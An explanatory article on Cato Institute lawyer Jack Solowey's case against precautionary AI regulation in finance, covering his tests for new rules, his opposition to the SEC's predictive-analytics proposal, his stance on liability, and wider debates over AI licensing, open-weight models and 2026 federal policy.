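# Jack Solowey's libertarian case against precautionary AI regulation

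## Who is Jack Solowey, and what has he written about AI regulation?

Jack Solowey is an American lawyer who covers financial technology for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote a handful of articles, and co-wrote one long regulatory filing, against proposals to regulate artificial intelligence in finance. He argues that regulators should show that AI has created a new risk before they write a new rule, aim the rule narrowly, and count the benefits it would destroy. Other libertarians have made similar arguments about AI in general, including the most powerful models. Solowey's texts are almost entirely about finance, which limits how far anyone can cite him in the wider debate.

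Solowey worked on privacy law and digital currencies before he turned to AI. The Cato Institute's biography, *Jack Solowey*, lists a history degree from the University of Pennsylvania and a law degree from New York University, where he won a prize for a student paper on digital currencies. He interned at Cato in 2012, practiced in the privacy and cybersecurity group of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, and then joined Cato's Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives. He has testified before Congress on financial technology and digital assets.

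Solowey probably added AI to his subjects later. The Federalist Society's profile, *Jack Solowey*, mentions cryptocurrencies, financial technology and decentralized finance (financial services that run on blockchain software instead of through a bank or broker), but not AI. Cato's page and Human Progress' *Jack Solowey* both add AI to the list. The Human Progress page also gives his post as policy analyst at the center. None of the three pages is dated, so that title may be out of date.

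Much of Solowey's work is about crypto. CoinDesk's *Jack Solowey* page lists four opinion pieces, all on the subject: two on stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency), one on the rules for crypto exchanges, and one defending decentralized finance. In the most recent, he opposes giving the Federal Reserve oversight of stablecoins. It includes a photograph from September 2024, so he was still publishing on crypto after his last known article on AI.

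### Precaution and permission

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and calls for regulation followed within months. Melugin (2023), in *We need to avoid a 'ready, fire, aim!' approach to AI regulation*, described the reaction as a panic and noted that some industry insiders had asked for a pause in development. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to create a licensing agency.

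Much of the dispute that followed was about the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, an activity that may cause serious harm should be restricted until it is shown to be safe, even if the evidence of harm is incomplete. In practice, the innovator has to prove safety. The libertarian default is that people may build and use a new technology unless someone shows that it does harm.

Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay against AI licensing, makes the standard libertarian objection that followers of the precautionary principle count the harms a technology might do but neglect the benefits a restriction would prevent, with no good reason for weighting one above the other. The essay also calls the principle self-refuting, because slowing innovation is itself dangerous. A poorer society with fewer tools is worse at dealing with every other threat, so a consistent follower of the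 principle would have to limit the restrictions too. This second argument works against a crude version of the principle, but a defender can reply that the two dangers differ in size or in whether they can be undone, and the dispute is then about evidence again.

The two defaults lead to the same decision when the evidence is good. Both would restrict a product that clearly poisons people, for example. They lead to different decisions when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new technology, and the choice between them then depends on which mistake would do more harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has urged Congress to make that choice for AI as it did for the internet in the 1990s, with a national framework that favors innovation.

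Solowey does not use the phrase "precautionary principle" in his main articles on AI in finance or in his regulatory filing. The term comes from the wider debate, but he can be described as an opponent of precautionary regulation because he puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

Two kinds of rule dominate that debate, licensing and safety mandates. Licensing, the purest form of precaution, legally requires developers to get a government's permission before building or releasing an AI model. Proposals of this kind continued after 2023. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, recounts how the Trump administration suggested a federal vetting scheme that would have blocked the release of unsafe models, then quickly retreated. A safety mandate is a legal duty, such as testing or reporting, that developers must meet without needing prior permission. *AI Safety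 and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) reduces that year's leading proposals to two steps: setting standards for developing and deploying models, then creating mechanisms to make developers comply. Such a scheme amounts to licensing if the mechanism requires permission before building or release.

The usual regulatory target is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model, often loosely called open source, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A frontier model can also be open-weight. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that open-weight AI lies outside central control by design, which makes it difficult for regulators to attach conditions after release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that the risks of models behind the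 frontier are increasingly familiar, while a model at the frontier may bring new ones. This distinction matters for anyone who, like Solowey, asks whether a risk is new.

### The articles of 2023

Solowey's *AI will revolutionise financial advice* appeared in iai News, the online magazine of the Institute of Art and Ideas, on May 10, 2023. It discusses large language models as financial advisers. Older "robo-advisers" such as Betterment and Wealthfront used scripted menus and fixed investment formulas, whereas a language model can take any question a client asks. Solowey doubted that policymakers would respond well with a comprehensive new regulatory scheme, given their record on financial technology. He proposed looking to the common law of agency, the centuries-old law on what people owe each other when one acts on the other's behalf. It already assigns responsibility when an agent goes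 wrong, and he thought it flexible enough to apply to software that acts with some autonomy.

This had some precedent. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had issued guidance indicating that an adviser's fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest also applied to robo-advisers. So even in his first article on the subject, Solowey wanted existing law applied to new tools rather than no law at all.

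He next criticized Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. Gensler gave a speech on AI at the National Press Club on July 17, 2023, and on July 26 the commission proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of "predictive data analytics", which include AI. Five days later, Solowey published "The Untested Assumptions in SEC Chair Gensler's Pivot to AI" on Cato's blog. He later cited that post in support of a question he credits to his colleague Jennifer Schulp, which is whether applying AI to a financial activity meaningfully changes what the activity is.

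The fullest statement of his general approach came on September 13, 2023, in the legal news service Law360. Solowey (2023), in *Regulators Must Avert Overreach When Targeting AI*, surveyed what eight federal financial agencies or their officials had said about AI that year, and sorted it into five concerns:

- Competence. Regulators want AI tools to be fit for purpose. They worry about unreliable estimates, and about chatbots that give customers wrong or useless answers.
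- Data protection. Hackers might disrupt AI services or steal personal information, and firms might mishandle the data that trains a model or that customers type into it.
- Bias, which perhaps got the most attention. A model that learns from unrepresentative or historically skewed data may discriminate unlawfully. It may treat someone differently because of a protected trait, or apply a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately shuts a protected group out.
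- Duties to customers. A firm might train a model to favor its own profits over a client's interests, and a chatbot that never gives a clear answer might amount to unfair dealing.
- Transparency. Some systems are black-box models, whose individual predictions even their developers cannot fully explain. Regulators see that as a risk in itself and as an obstacle to finding the others, since bias is hard to root out of a decision that nobody can trace.

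Solowey does not dismiss these aims, but he argues that regulators tend to mistake old risks for new ones, and he offers tests in the article for telling them apart. The five concerns favor his argument because they all involve harm to customers of regulated firms, under laws that already forbid fraud and discrimination. That gives him a strong basis for asking why the existing rules aren't enough. None of the five involves mass casualties or loss of human control over AI.

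### The fight over the SEC rule

Four weeks later, Schulp and Solowey sent the SEC a 21-page comment letter (Cato Institute, 2023) asking it to withdraw the July proposal. The letter is the most detailed piece on AI that Solowey has signed. The rule would have made brokers and investment advisers check nearly any technology they used with investors for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the client's, the firm would have had to "eliminate, or neutralize" its effect, and telling the client about it would not have been enough.

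Schulp and Solowey made two main objections in the letter. The first was that the definition of covered technology was so broad that it included spreadsheets and, as one SEC commissioner observed, probably calculators. The second was that the law already dealt with the problem. Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 standard of conduct, covers brokers' recommendations; advisers owe fiduciary duties; and anti-fraud rules apply to everyone. Schulp and Solowey accepted that technology carries risks, but they saw no reason to hold advice given with software to a higher standard than advice given without it, and they preferred disclosure as the remedy.

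To show what investors stood to lose, the letter cites survey evidence that younger, poorer and more racially diverse people had entered the stock market, and that 44% of investors placed trades on a mobile app, up from 30% in 2018. Those gains came from phone apps and commission-free trading, so they count against a rule broad enough to cover phone apps but are little help in judging what investors would lose under a narrower rule on advanced AI. The benefits the letter cites for AI itself are mostly prospective, such as a chatbot that answers a novice's questions in their own language. A Cato Institute commentary on the same rule makes the same case more harshly, calling Gensler a contender for the government's "chief techno-pessimist".

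The SEC dropped the rule in 2025. Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* (2025) lists it among 14 Biden-era proposals that the commission withdrew under its new chair, Paul Atkins. The change of administration is enough to explain the withdrawal, and there is no sign that the Cato letter was decisive. Still, the commission's tone is now much closer to Solowey's. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) warned that the SEC can stifle innovation if it is too inclined to treat new things as suspect.

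### Who should pay when a user breaks the law

Solowey's latest known article on AI is *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review on April 8, 2024. It argues against the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when someone used their tools to violate securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

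His argument rests on the "least cost avoider" principle from the economics of law, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A brokerage that uses a general-purpose model has a compliance department and knows what it is using the model for. He argues that even an amateur can usually get legal advice on one specific plan for less than it would cost the provider to guard against every possible securities violation by every user. He adds that plaintiffs and agencies would still pursue the provider because it has more money, and the people who broke the law would get off lightly. He also objects that the bill would deem the provider to have had the required state of mind, when private fraud suits under the main securities statute normally require proof of intent to deceive.

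He concedes that having a single, clearly liable party makes the legal system cheaper. He compares costs one user at a time, however, and does not address the fact that a provider can sometimes change a model once and stop the same misuse by thousands of people. The provider may well be able to prevent the harm at lower cost in those cases. The article gives no cost figures, and its wording ("unlikely", "probably") is suitably cautious. One of its legal points does not extend beyond finance, because product liability in most US states excludes purely economic losses but covers physical injury.

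On August 6, 2026, Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a bill with the same name as the earlier one, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). Its stated purpose is to give the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior federal regulators, duties regarding AI.

### What his record leaves out

All of these texts are about finance. Solowey has no known article, filing or testimony about frontier models, open-weight models, AI licensing or catastrophic risk (the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm).

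The nearest he comes is in the iai News article, where he mentions in passing that people have described the stakes of getting AI policy wrong as potentially unbounded, because of both existential risk and the benefits society would miss. He also jokes that society has more experience with financial regulation than with stopping a superintelligence from "turning everyone into paperclips", a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is making paperclips consumes everything else to do it. Read strictly, the joke implies that experience with brokers and banks is no guide to superintelligence, but it is too slight to establish his position.

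Financial firms adopted AI early, and Solowey concludes in Law360 that understanding the future of AI policy will probably mean grappling with financial policy. His cases are therefore worth taking seriously as early examples, though they may not generalize.

Other writers associated with Cato have gone further. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, which Cato published, Levine (2025) applies the argument from lost benefits to AI laws across the states. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, has argued for light-touch regulation even as more powerful models arrive, on the grounds that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits. Neither text is evidence of Solowey's own views.

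## How does Solowey decide whether an AI risk justifies a new rule?

In the Law360 article, Solowey asks regulators to do three things before they write a rule about AI: validate the risk, target the harm narrowly, and count the benefits people would lose. He sets no thresholds for these principles, so two people could apply them honestly and still disagree. They still work as tests because a proposal can fail any one of them. For instance, a rule may address a real and new risk but be far too broad.

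### Checking that the risk is new

To validate a risk, Solowey first asks Schulp's question of whether AI meaningfully changes the character of an activity. He thinks most AI risks in finance have a clear counterpart in finance without AI. For example, a broker who steers clients toward the fund that pays the highest commission has the same conflict of interest whether the advice comes by phone or from a chatbot. Solowey then asks whether the law already tolerates the same fault in people. Under his approach, a new rule is justified only if the regulator can also explain why existing rules can't deal with the fault.

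In his iai News article, Solowey argues that the rules for robo-advisers fit language models poorly. Those rules work because a company registers as an investment adviser and answers for its software. But users decide what a general-purpose model is for, and an AI agent might give investment advice as one small step in carrying out a request to put someone's affairs in order. Solowey also expected capable open models to spread so widely that registering every one that might give advice would be hopeless.

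Solowey accepts that AI can make existing rules inadequate, but he looks to agency law rather than a new statute to fill the gap. A developer who advertised a model as an investment adviser would be a better candidate for liability than one who warned users against relying on it for investments. The approach is weakest on remedies. Solowey suggests that the model itself could owe the client a fiduciary duty, but concedes that recovering money from software is close to impossible at present. The client might still be able to undo trades or sue a negligent developer. A regulator could reasonably cite the difficulty of recovering money from the model as a reason existing law isn't enough.

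### Comparing AI with human error

Solowey writes that if existing rules do not demand perfection from human advisers and customer service staff, the presumption should be against demanding it from AI.

An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose human advisers give unsuitable advice to 8% of their clients and a chatbot gives it to 5%. A regulator then bans any chatbot that makes errors but doesn't change the standard for humans. No chatbot can comply, so clients go back to human advisers, and 30 more out of every 1,000 get unsuitable advice.

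The arithmetic assumes that the errors are equally costly. If the average chatbot error cost a client twice as much as the average human error, 50 chatbot errors would do as much damage as 100 human ones, and the human advisers would be the safer choice. Someone also has to measure both error rates on similar clients. Solowey writes in iai News that language models had, by some measures, already proved more helpful than human experts at answering financial questions, but those measures are not error rates for personal advice.

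The same article offers a second benchmark based on what the technology can attain. A chatbot whose knowledge stops in 2021 might face a lower standard than an agent with internet access. The two benchmarks can conflict, since software could meet the second by being as good as the technology allows and still be worse than a human adviser. Solowey wants to leave room for gradual improvement and thinks many users would accept the risk. A regulator concerned mainly with the client would have reason to prefer the comparison with humans.

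### Judging results without understanding the process

Black-box models are Solowey's main example of a problem that rules should target narrowly. He opposes severe restrictions on their use and favors outcome-based rules, which judge what a system does instead of how it was built or reaches its results. He illustrates this with an example from medicine, the antibiotic halicin (spelled "helicin" in his article).

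Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported the discovery of halicin in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*. They trained a neural network on laboratory measurements of how well different compounds (2,335 of them, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*) stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network learned to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would work as an antibiotic. The researchers then ran it on the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds, according to *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*. It picked out halicin, which is chemically unlike conventional antibiotics.

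In the laboratory, halicin killed a wide range of bacteria, including the one that causes tuberculosis and some that resist carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics. It also worked in mice against two infections, one of them caused by a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists a very broad range of drugs. In a separate and much larger search, the team applied the model to more than 107 million molecules from the ZINC15 database. They tested 23 of its predictions, and eight were antibacterial.

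Researchers could test whether halicin kills bacteria without knowing why the network chose it. The larger search may illustrate Solowey's point even better, because 15 of its 23 predictions failed and the failures wasted only some laboratory work. A model that is right about a third of the time is very useful when checking its answers is safe and takes little work. Researchers could also explain how the drug works without explaining how the model works. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* explains that halicin breaks down the difference in acidity across a bacterium's membrane.

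The example is a good argument against banning unexplained models from research. It is a weaker argument for letting products onto the market and judging them afterwards, because drug companies must run trials and get a regulator's approval, based on the results, before they can sell a drug.

Solowey says that black-box predictions in financial markets are testable in a similar way. That is plausible for a trading strategy, which a firm can try on past data or with a little money, although a strategy that worked last year may fail when the market changes. Lending predictions are harder to test because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Gensler (2023), in *"Isaac Newton to AI" Remarks before the National Press Club*, asked why a model would approve one person for a loan and reject another. An outcome-based rule can detect discrimination by comparing approval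 rates across groups, but it can't provide the reason for an individual rejection, which US law already requires lenders to give. Outcome-based rules also assume that people can safely observe a bad result and correct it, which is not true of every harm that people fear from AI.

### Counting lost benefits

Solowey's remaining requirement is that regulators always give equal consideration to the expected value of AI's benefits and of its risks. Expected value is the size of a gain or loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of gaining $1 billion counts for as much as a 10% chance of losing it. This comparison could still favor a rule.

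Solowey's best example concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's warning that chatbots could make financial services harder to use for customers who speak little English. He expects advanced chatbots to make them easier to use, since they can work in more languages than a typical call center and adjust an explanation to the customer's education. As an example of the right way to discuss a risk, he quotes Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who raised the danger of biased lending algorithms but added that machine learning could extend credit to people who otherwise can't get it.

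He grants that none of these benefits is guaranteed. They are also hard to estimate, because nobody keeps records of products that firms decided not to build. A regulator who follows his advice will often have to compare a documented harm with a forecast benefit. Expected value also leaves out who gains and who loses, so a chatbot that saves most clients a little money and ruins a few could still show a large net benefit.

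### Scale and correlated failure

Regulators often cite scale as what is new about AI. Solowey replies that reaching more customers more often does not necessarily make any given interaction riskier. Anyone who thinks quantity matters in itself still has to explain why existing rules are inadequate, since a ban on deceiving clients, for example, applies however many conversations there are.

In a footnote, Solowey adds a rule of thumb that new guidance is most appropriate when a technology reduces risks and so makes old rules unfit, and least appropriate when it merely expands a business whose risks are long understood. For example, a rule against middlemen stealing clients' money has little purpose if software has replaced the middleman. The rule of thumb is one-sided because both parts favor fewer restrictions. It doesn't cover technology that makes each interaction riskier, so those cases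 depend on the earlier question of whether AI has changed the activity.

The argument about individual interactions is sound, but some risks don't arise from any single interaction. Gensler argued that AI could make the financial system more fragile if many firms get the same signal from one base model or data supplier and act alike. He and Lily Bailey had explored the problem in a paper written at MIT. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes the paper's warning that models built on the same datasets are likely to make highly correlated predictions, which cause herding. Gensler cited the FICO credit score as an existing example of such a "monoculture", according to Jim Hamilton Blog (2023).

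Another invented example shows how this differs from ordinary scale. A hundred funds each use a model that has a 5% chance of misjudging a particular market shock. On average five funds get it wrong, whether they use separate models or share one. If the models are separate and their errors independent, the chance that 20 or more funds are wrong is below one in a million. If all the funds share one model, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong at once. The risk to each fund is the same in both cases, so a test applied only to individual interactions would not detect the difference.

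Solowey does not answer this objection in the Law360 article, which cites Gensler's speech only on data privacy, and his letter to the SEC with Schulp doesn't discuss herding. We can still apply his tests to the objection. Herding is older than AI, and the FICO example supports both sides, because it shows that monocultures exist and that lenders have lived with one for decades. But Gensler disputes that existing rules are adequate. Guidance on managing model risk mostly addresses the risks of individual firms, and he said that even an updated version would not be sufficient for risks to the whole system. His argument seems to be enough for the objection to pass validation.

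Gensler's argument is vulnerable on narrow targeting. Axios reported that he had a long list of regulatory measures that would help, but he thought that even all of them together would not be enough. A critic who shares Solowey's views could say that a regulator should not write a rule without some reason to expect it to work. This would be a fair objection to a particular rule, but it would not show that the risk is small. The matter was still open in May 2026, when the panel at the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session 4* (2026) discussed whether common AI models could drive new forms of herding.

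### The SEC proposal as a test case

Solowey examined only one rule in detail, the SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. The commission voted 3–2 to propose it, according to JD Supra. The SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* explains that the proposal grew partly out of a staff report on the GameStop episode of 2021, when small investors using trading apps drove up the video game retailer's share price.

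The proposal would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest that put them ahead of their clients, and to keep records of how they had checked their technology. It defined a conflict very broadly, as any case in which the technology took any interest of the firm into account.

The risk of herding does little to justify this rule. Jim Hamilton Blog reports that Gensler himself distinguished the "micro" risks the proposal dealt with, such as conflicts of interest, from the "macro" risk of dependence on a few models. Better Markets' *SEC's Predictive Data Analytics Rule Will Help Eliminate Conflicts Of Interest* (2024) makes a better argument for the rule, that firms use data on investors' behavior to send prompts and nudges that keep them trading too much. If that is right, the technology does change a firm's interaction with an individual investor, because the software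 can learn which prompts work on that person.

Schulp and Solowey deny that this is a new kind of conflict. In their Cato Institute letter, they argue that it arises, as it always has, because the firm earns more when clients trade more or buy products with higher margins. Technology changes how the firm studies its customers and talks to them, but sellers have always done both. They also question how well the nudges work, citing a randomized experiment by Philipp Chapkovski, Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican in which game-like features raised trading by 5.17% on average. The researchers attributed about 70% of the extra trading on gamified platforms to the kind of people who choose them, and only 30% to the features.

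The experiment is useful evidence against the more alarming claims about trading apps, but weaker evidence about AI. It tested rewards and design features, not a model that learns each investor's weaknesses. The average effect of 5% could also include large effects on a few people.

In the letter, Schulp and Solowey point out that the commission contradicts itself on black-box models. One passage of the proposal says that firms using such models "likely may not" meet the requirements, and another says that meeting them would be impossible. Schulp and Solowey warn of a de facto ban and suggest disclosure instead, since a firm knows what it earns from each product and can tell the client, however opaque the model. Clients don't know exactly what a human adviser is thinking either, but they understand what it means for the adviser to have a stake in the sale.

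Disclosure works well for a product that involves a conflict of interest, but less well for nudges, because a client who reads that the firm profits from trading still doesn't know that the app has learned when to prompt them. The SEC had similarly argued that disclosure corrects a lack of information but not the exploitation of psychological biases. Schulp and Solowey answer that labels such as "Ad" already convey a financial stake quickly, and that knowing an advertisement is targeted can affect whether people shop around. However, disclosure isn't an outcome-based rule. Under a rule closer to the Law360 article's approach, regulators might compare how investors fare with and without the prompts, and intervene where the prompts do harm.

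The commission acknowledged that some firms would abandon technologies that were too costly to evaluate, and that investors would lose their benefits. Schulp and Solowey thought it gave these losses too little weight, but they didn't quantify them, so their letter doesn't show whether the rule would have cost investors more than it saved them. Their argument that the proposal was too broad is much stronger. *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising*, an article in the *Buffalo Law Review*, also criticizes the proposal's sweeping definitions and its departure from the SEC's usual reliance on disclosure.

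The withdrawal took effect on June 17, 2025, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), and the commission would have to issue a new proposal to regulate in this area. Advisers are still subject to the SEC's 2019 interpretation of their fiduciary duty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (2025) explains that this interpretation generally lets them address conflicts of interest through full disclosure and the client's informed consent.

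## Would licensing protect the public or the largest AI companies?

Solowey is not known to have written about licensing AI models, but he has doubted that regulators could register every open model that might give investment advice. The same doubt would apply to a licensing agency.

In a Cato Institute commentary, Solowey described two reporting duties in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers of certain "dual-use foundation models" would have to report their activities to the government, and companies providing large amounts of computing power would have to report foreign customers who used it to train models that could help with cyberattacks. Solowey passed no judgment on either duty. He criticized the part of the order that "encouraged" financial agencies to "consider" new rules, because it gave them no framework for confirming that AI had raised a risk or for limiting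 the cost of intervention. He feared that agencies would read the soft wording as a call to regulate quickly.

In The Regulatory Review, Solowey quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce. That prediction applies to the whole industry. Other writers make the more common objection to licensing, that it would help large AI companies at the expense of small ones. This objection fits Solowey's test of lost benefits, because customers lose out if a rule keeps a better or cheaper product off the market.

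### Altman's proposal and the case against it

In testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman called for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke licenses and make developers comply with safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a similar position.

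Licensing is attractive because an agency can block a model's release before it does harm, while a court can punish the developer afterward. The threat of losing a license is also stronger than the threat of a fine, because a company cannot sell its models without a license.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, responded the next day on a podcast from The Federalist. He called licensing a "pit of cronyism" and argued that it has historically been one of the best ways for leading firms to avoid competition.

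The argument begins with fixed costs. If getting a license took $5 million of testing, paperwork and legal advice, a firm with an annual budget of $20 million would spend 25% of it on the license, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. Delay could hurt the small firm even more. If approval takes six months and the firm has nothing else to sell, it could spend another $10 million on salaries and computing before it earns anything, while the large firm can keep selling its existing models.

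A licensing agency would have to decide which tests a model must pass. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the agency would need their advice. Those companies could sincerely recommend the tests they already run, and a standard based on those tests would suit them better than a rival with a different design. Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage, can therefore happen without bribery or even bad faith.

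If licensing costs and standards keep challengers out, existing firms face less pressure to cut prices or improve their products. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* makes this argument against Altman, pointing out that OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars in support. Chilson said he didn't know whether Altman meant to keep rivals out, and noted that OpenAI's charter had always envisioned cooperation with government. He thought licensing would likely keep rivals out whatever Altman intended.

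Chilson's evidence was the general history of licensing, which may not apply well to frontier models. He said anyone with a computer and a powerful graphics processor could build a model. That is true of small models, and requiring a license for all of them would do a lot of damage. At the frontier, the cost of computing already keeps most firms out. Another $5 million for licensing would matter little to a company that spends $1 billion on a model, although a six-month delay might well be a problem.

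He wanted agencies to regulate uses of AI instead. Vehicle regulators would handle driverless cars, and the FTC would act case by case against injury to consumers. He also asked what AI adds that is new, which is close to Solowey's first test. But he said people should think about existential harms separately, so his preference for regulating uses doesn't settle what to do about the most dangerous models.

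### Exempting small firms

The obvious reply to the cost argument is to exempt small firms. Altman's phrase "above a certain scale" implied a threshold, and California's SB 1047 specified a numerical one. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have imposed safety requirements on developers, such as writing and following a safety plan, but they would not have needed a license to release a model.

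SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The hypothetical firm with a $20 million budget couldn't train one, so it would have no compliance costs. For a richer challenger training a model just above the threshold, a $5 million compliance cost would add about 5% to the cost of training. That seems unlikely to decide who can compete, so the exemption largely answers the simple version of the entry-barrier argument.

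Critics replied that small developers often build on someone else's model instead of training their own. A startup might download an open-weight model that cost $200 million to train, then spend $100,000 adapting it to read medical records. The startup would have no duties under the bill, but it would have no model to adapt if the original developer decided that releasing the weights was too risky. In Fortune in August 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also worried that the bill's shutdown requirement would make people reluctant to build on models that might disappear.

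Lawmakers amended the bill to address some of these concerns. In the final version, the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and someone who modified a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million on the modification. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A cautious company might have stopped releasing model weights for that reason, but the bill was vetoed, so nobody knows whether any would have.

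Newsom, by contrast, argued that the threshold left out smaller, specialized models that could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. A cost threshold is easy to apply and protects small firms, but cost is only a rough guide to danger and becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper.

Exemptions also help less when there are many laws, because even a firm that is exempt from all of them has to pay someone to check. Levine notes that state and local lawmakers had proposed hundreds of bills affecting AI in the two years before his June 2025 paper.

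### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model. A licensing agency can make any of these a condition of the license. None of them works once people have downloaded the weights. The developer can't see what users do with their copies, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. If a license requires continuing supervision, an open-weight developer can comply only by not releasing the weights.

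Abundance Institute's *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* compares rules on development with rules on deployment, using the example of a nonprofit that builds an image generator. Rules on development might require the nonprofit to get a license or an audit before publishing the model, while rules on deployment would make the person who used it to create illegal sexual images liable. The institute prefers rules on deployment and warns that rules on development would concentrate power in a few large companies. The R Street Institute quotes an open-source developer who said that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with premarket licensing.

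Solowey's view of liability partly supports the same division. In The Regulatory Review, he notes that courts may excuse a manufacturer when the user has modified the product or used it abnormally, and suggests that prompting a model to break securities law could count. Retraining a downloaded model is a much clearer case of modification. His principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply also favors holding the user liable, since the developer has no control over the model after release.

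Before release, the same principle points to the developer, the only party who can then test the model and keep it private if the results are bad. If the possible harm is small, leaving it to users still makes sense. If one bad user could do enormous harm, the developer may be able to prevent it most easily, and may perhaps be the only one who can. Solowey's article doesn't address this case.

A letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argues that open weights expand access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. It compares them to open-source software, which the US military, scientific agencies and the largest technology companies use. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model directly, without the developer's permission, and may find faults that the developer missed or would rather not publish.

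Microsoft's record doesn't fit neatly with the theory that large companies want licensing to keep out small ones. Smith backed Altman's proposal in 2023, and Chilson accused the company of having used regulation against competitors in the past. But three years later, Microsoft published a defense of open weights. Commercial interest could explain that too, since a company that rents out computing power can profit from models it doesn't own. Large AI companies have different businesses, so a rule that protects one may hurt another.

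The gain in competition may also be smaller than it looks, because a startup with free weights still has to rent the machines to run them. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that open weights may create only the perception of more competition while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. It points out that today's dominant technology firms grew up in an era that embraced open-source software.

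Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, extends the capture argument to international competition. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, he calls a centralized partnership between government and "Big AI" the ultimate threat and says competition among open and closed models is often the best regulation. He was responding to the release of two powerful open models from China. An American licensing rule would not bind their developers, so a strict rule could leave American startups building on Chinese models.

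However, nobody can recall released weights. If a developer finds a dangerous ability a month after release, it can change a hosted model the same day, but not the copies people have downloaded. This matters less for faults such as biased or useless answers, because users can switch to a better model, whereas an attacker getting help with a serious cyberattack has no reason to switch.

Tiered release is a possible compromise. The developer gives the model first to government testers, then to a limited group of trusted users, and finally to everyone. The federal framework proposed in June 2026 follows roughly this order. For an open-weight model, the early stages could run on the developer's servers, so that testers could find faults before the developer releases the weights. A short delay would harm the public much less than a ban. But the developer cannot take the weights back after releasing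 them, and testers cannot anticipate in a few weeks every modification that users will make over the following years.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he postponed the ceremony hours before it was due to start, and that the draft had proposed voluntary government prescreening of AI products. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the draft, and that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

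The order Trump signed on June 2 is mainly about cybersecurity. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the government is to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) adds that officials had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They may also ask in advance whether a model they are building is likely to be covered.

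The order expressly rules out reading any of this as mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers can legally refuse to take part, so the framework is not licensing in the ordinary sense, or even a safety mandate. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order also prioritizes prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks. This punishes harmful use and should please critics like Chilson.

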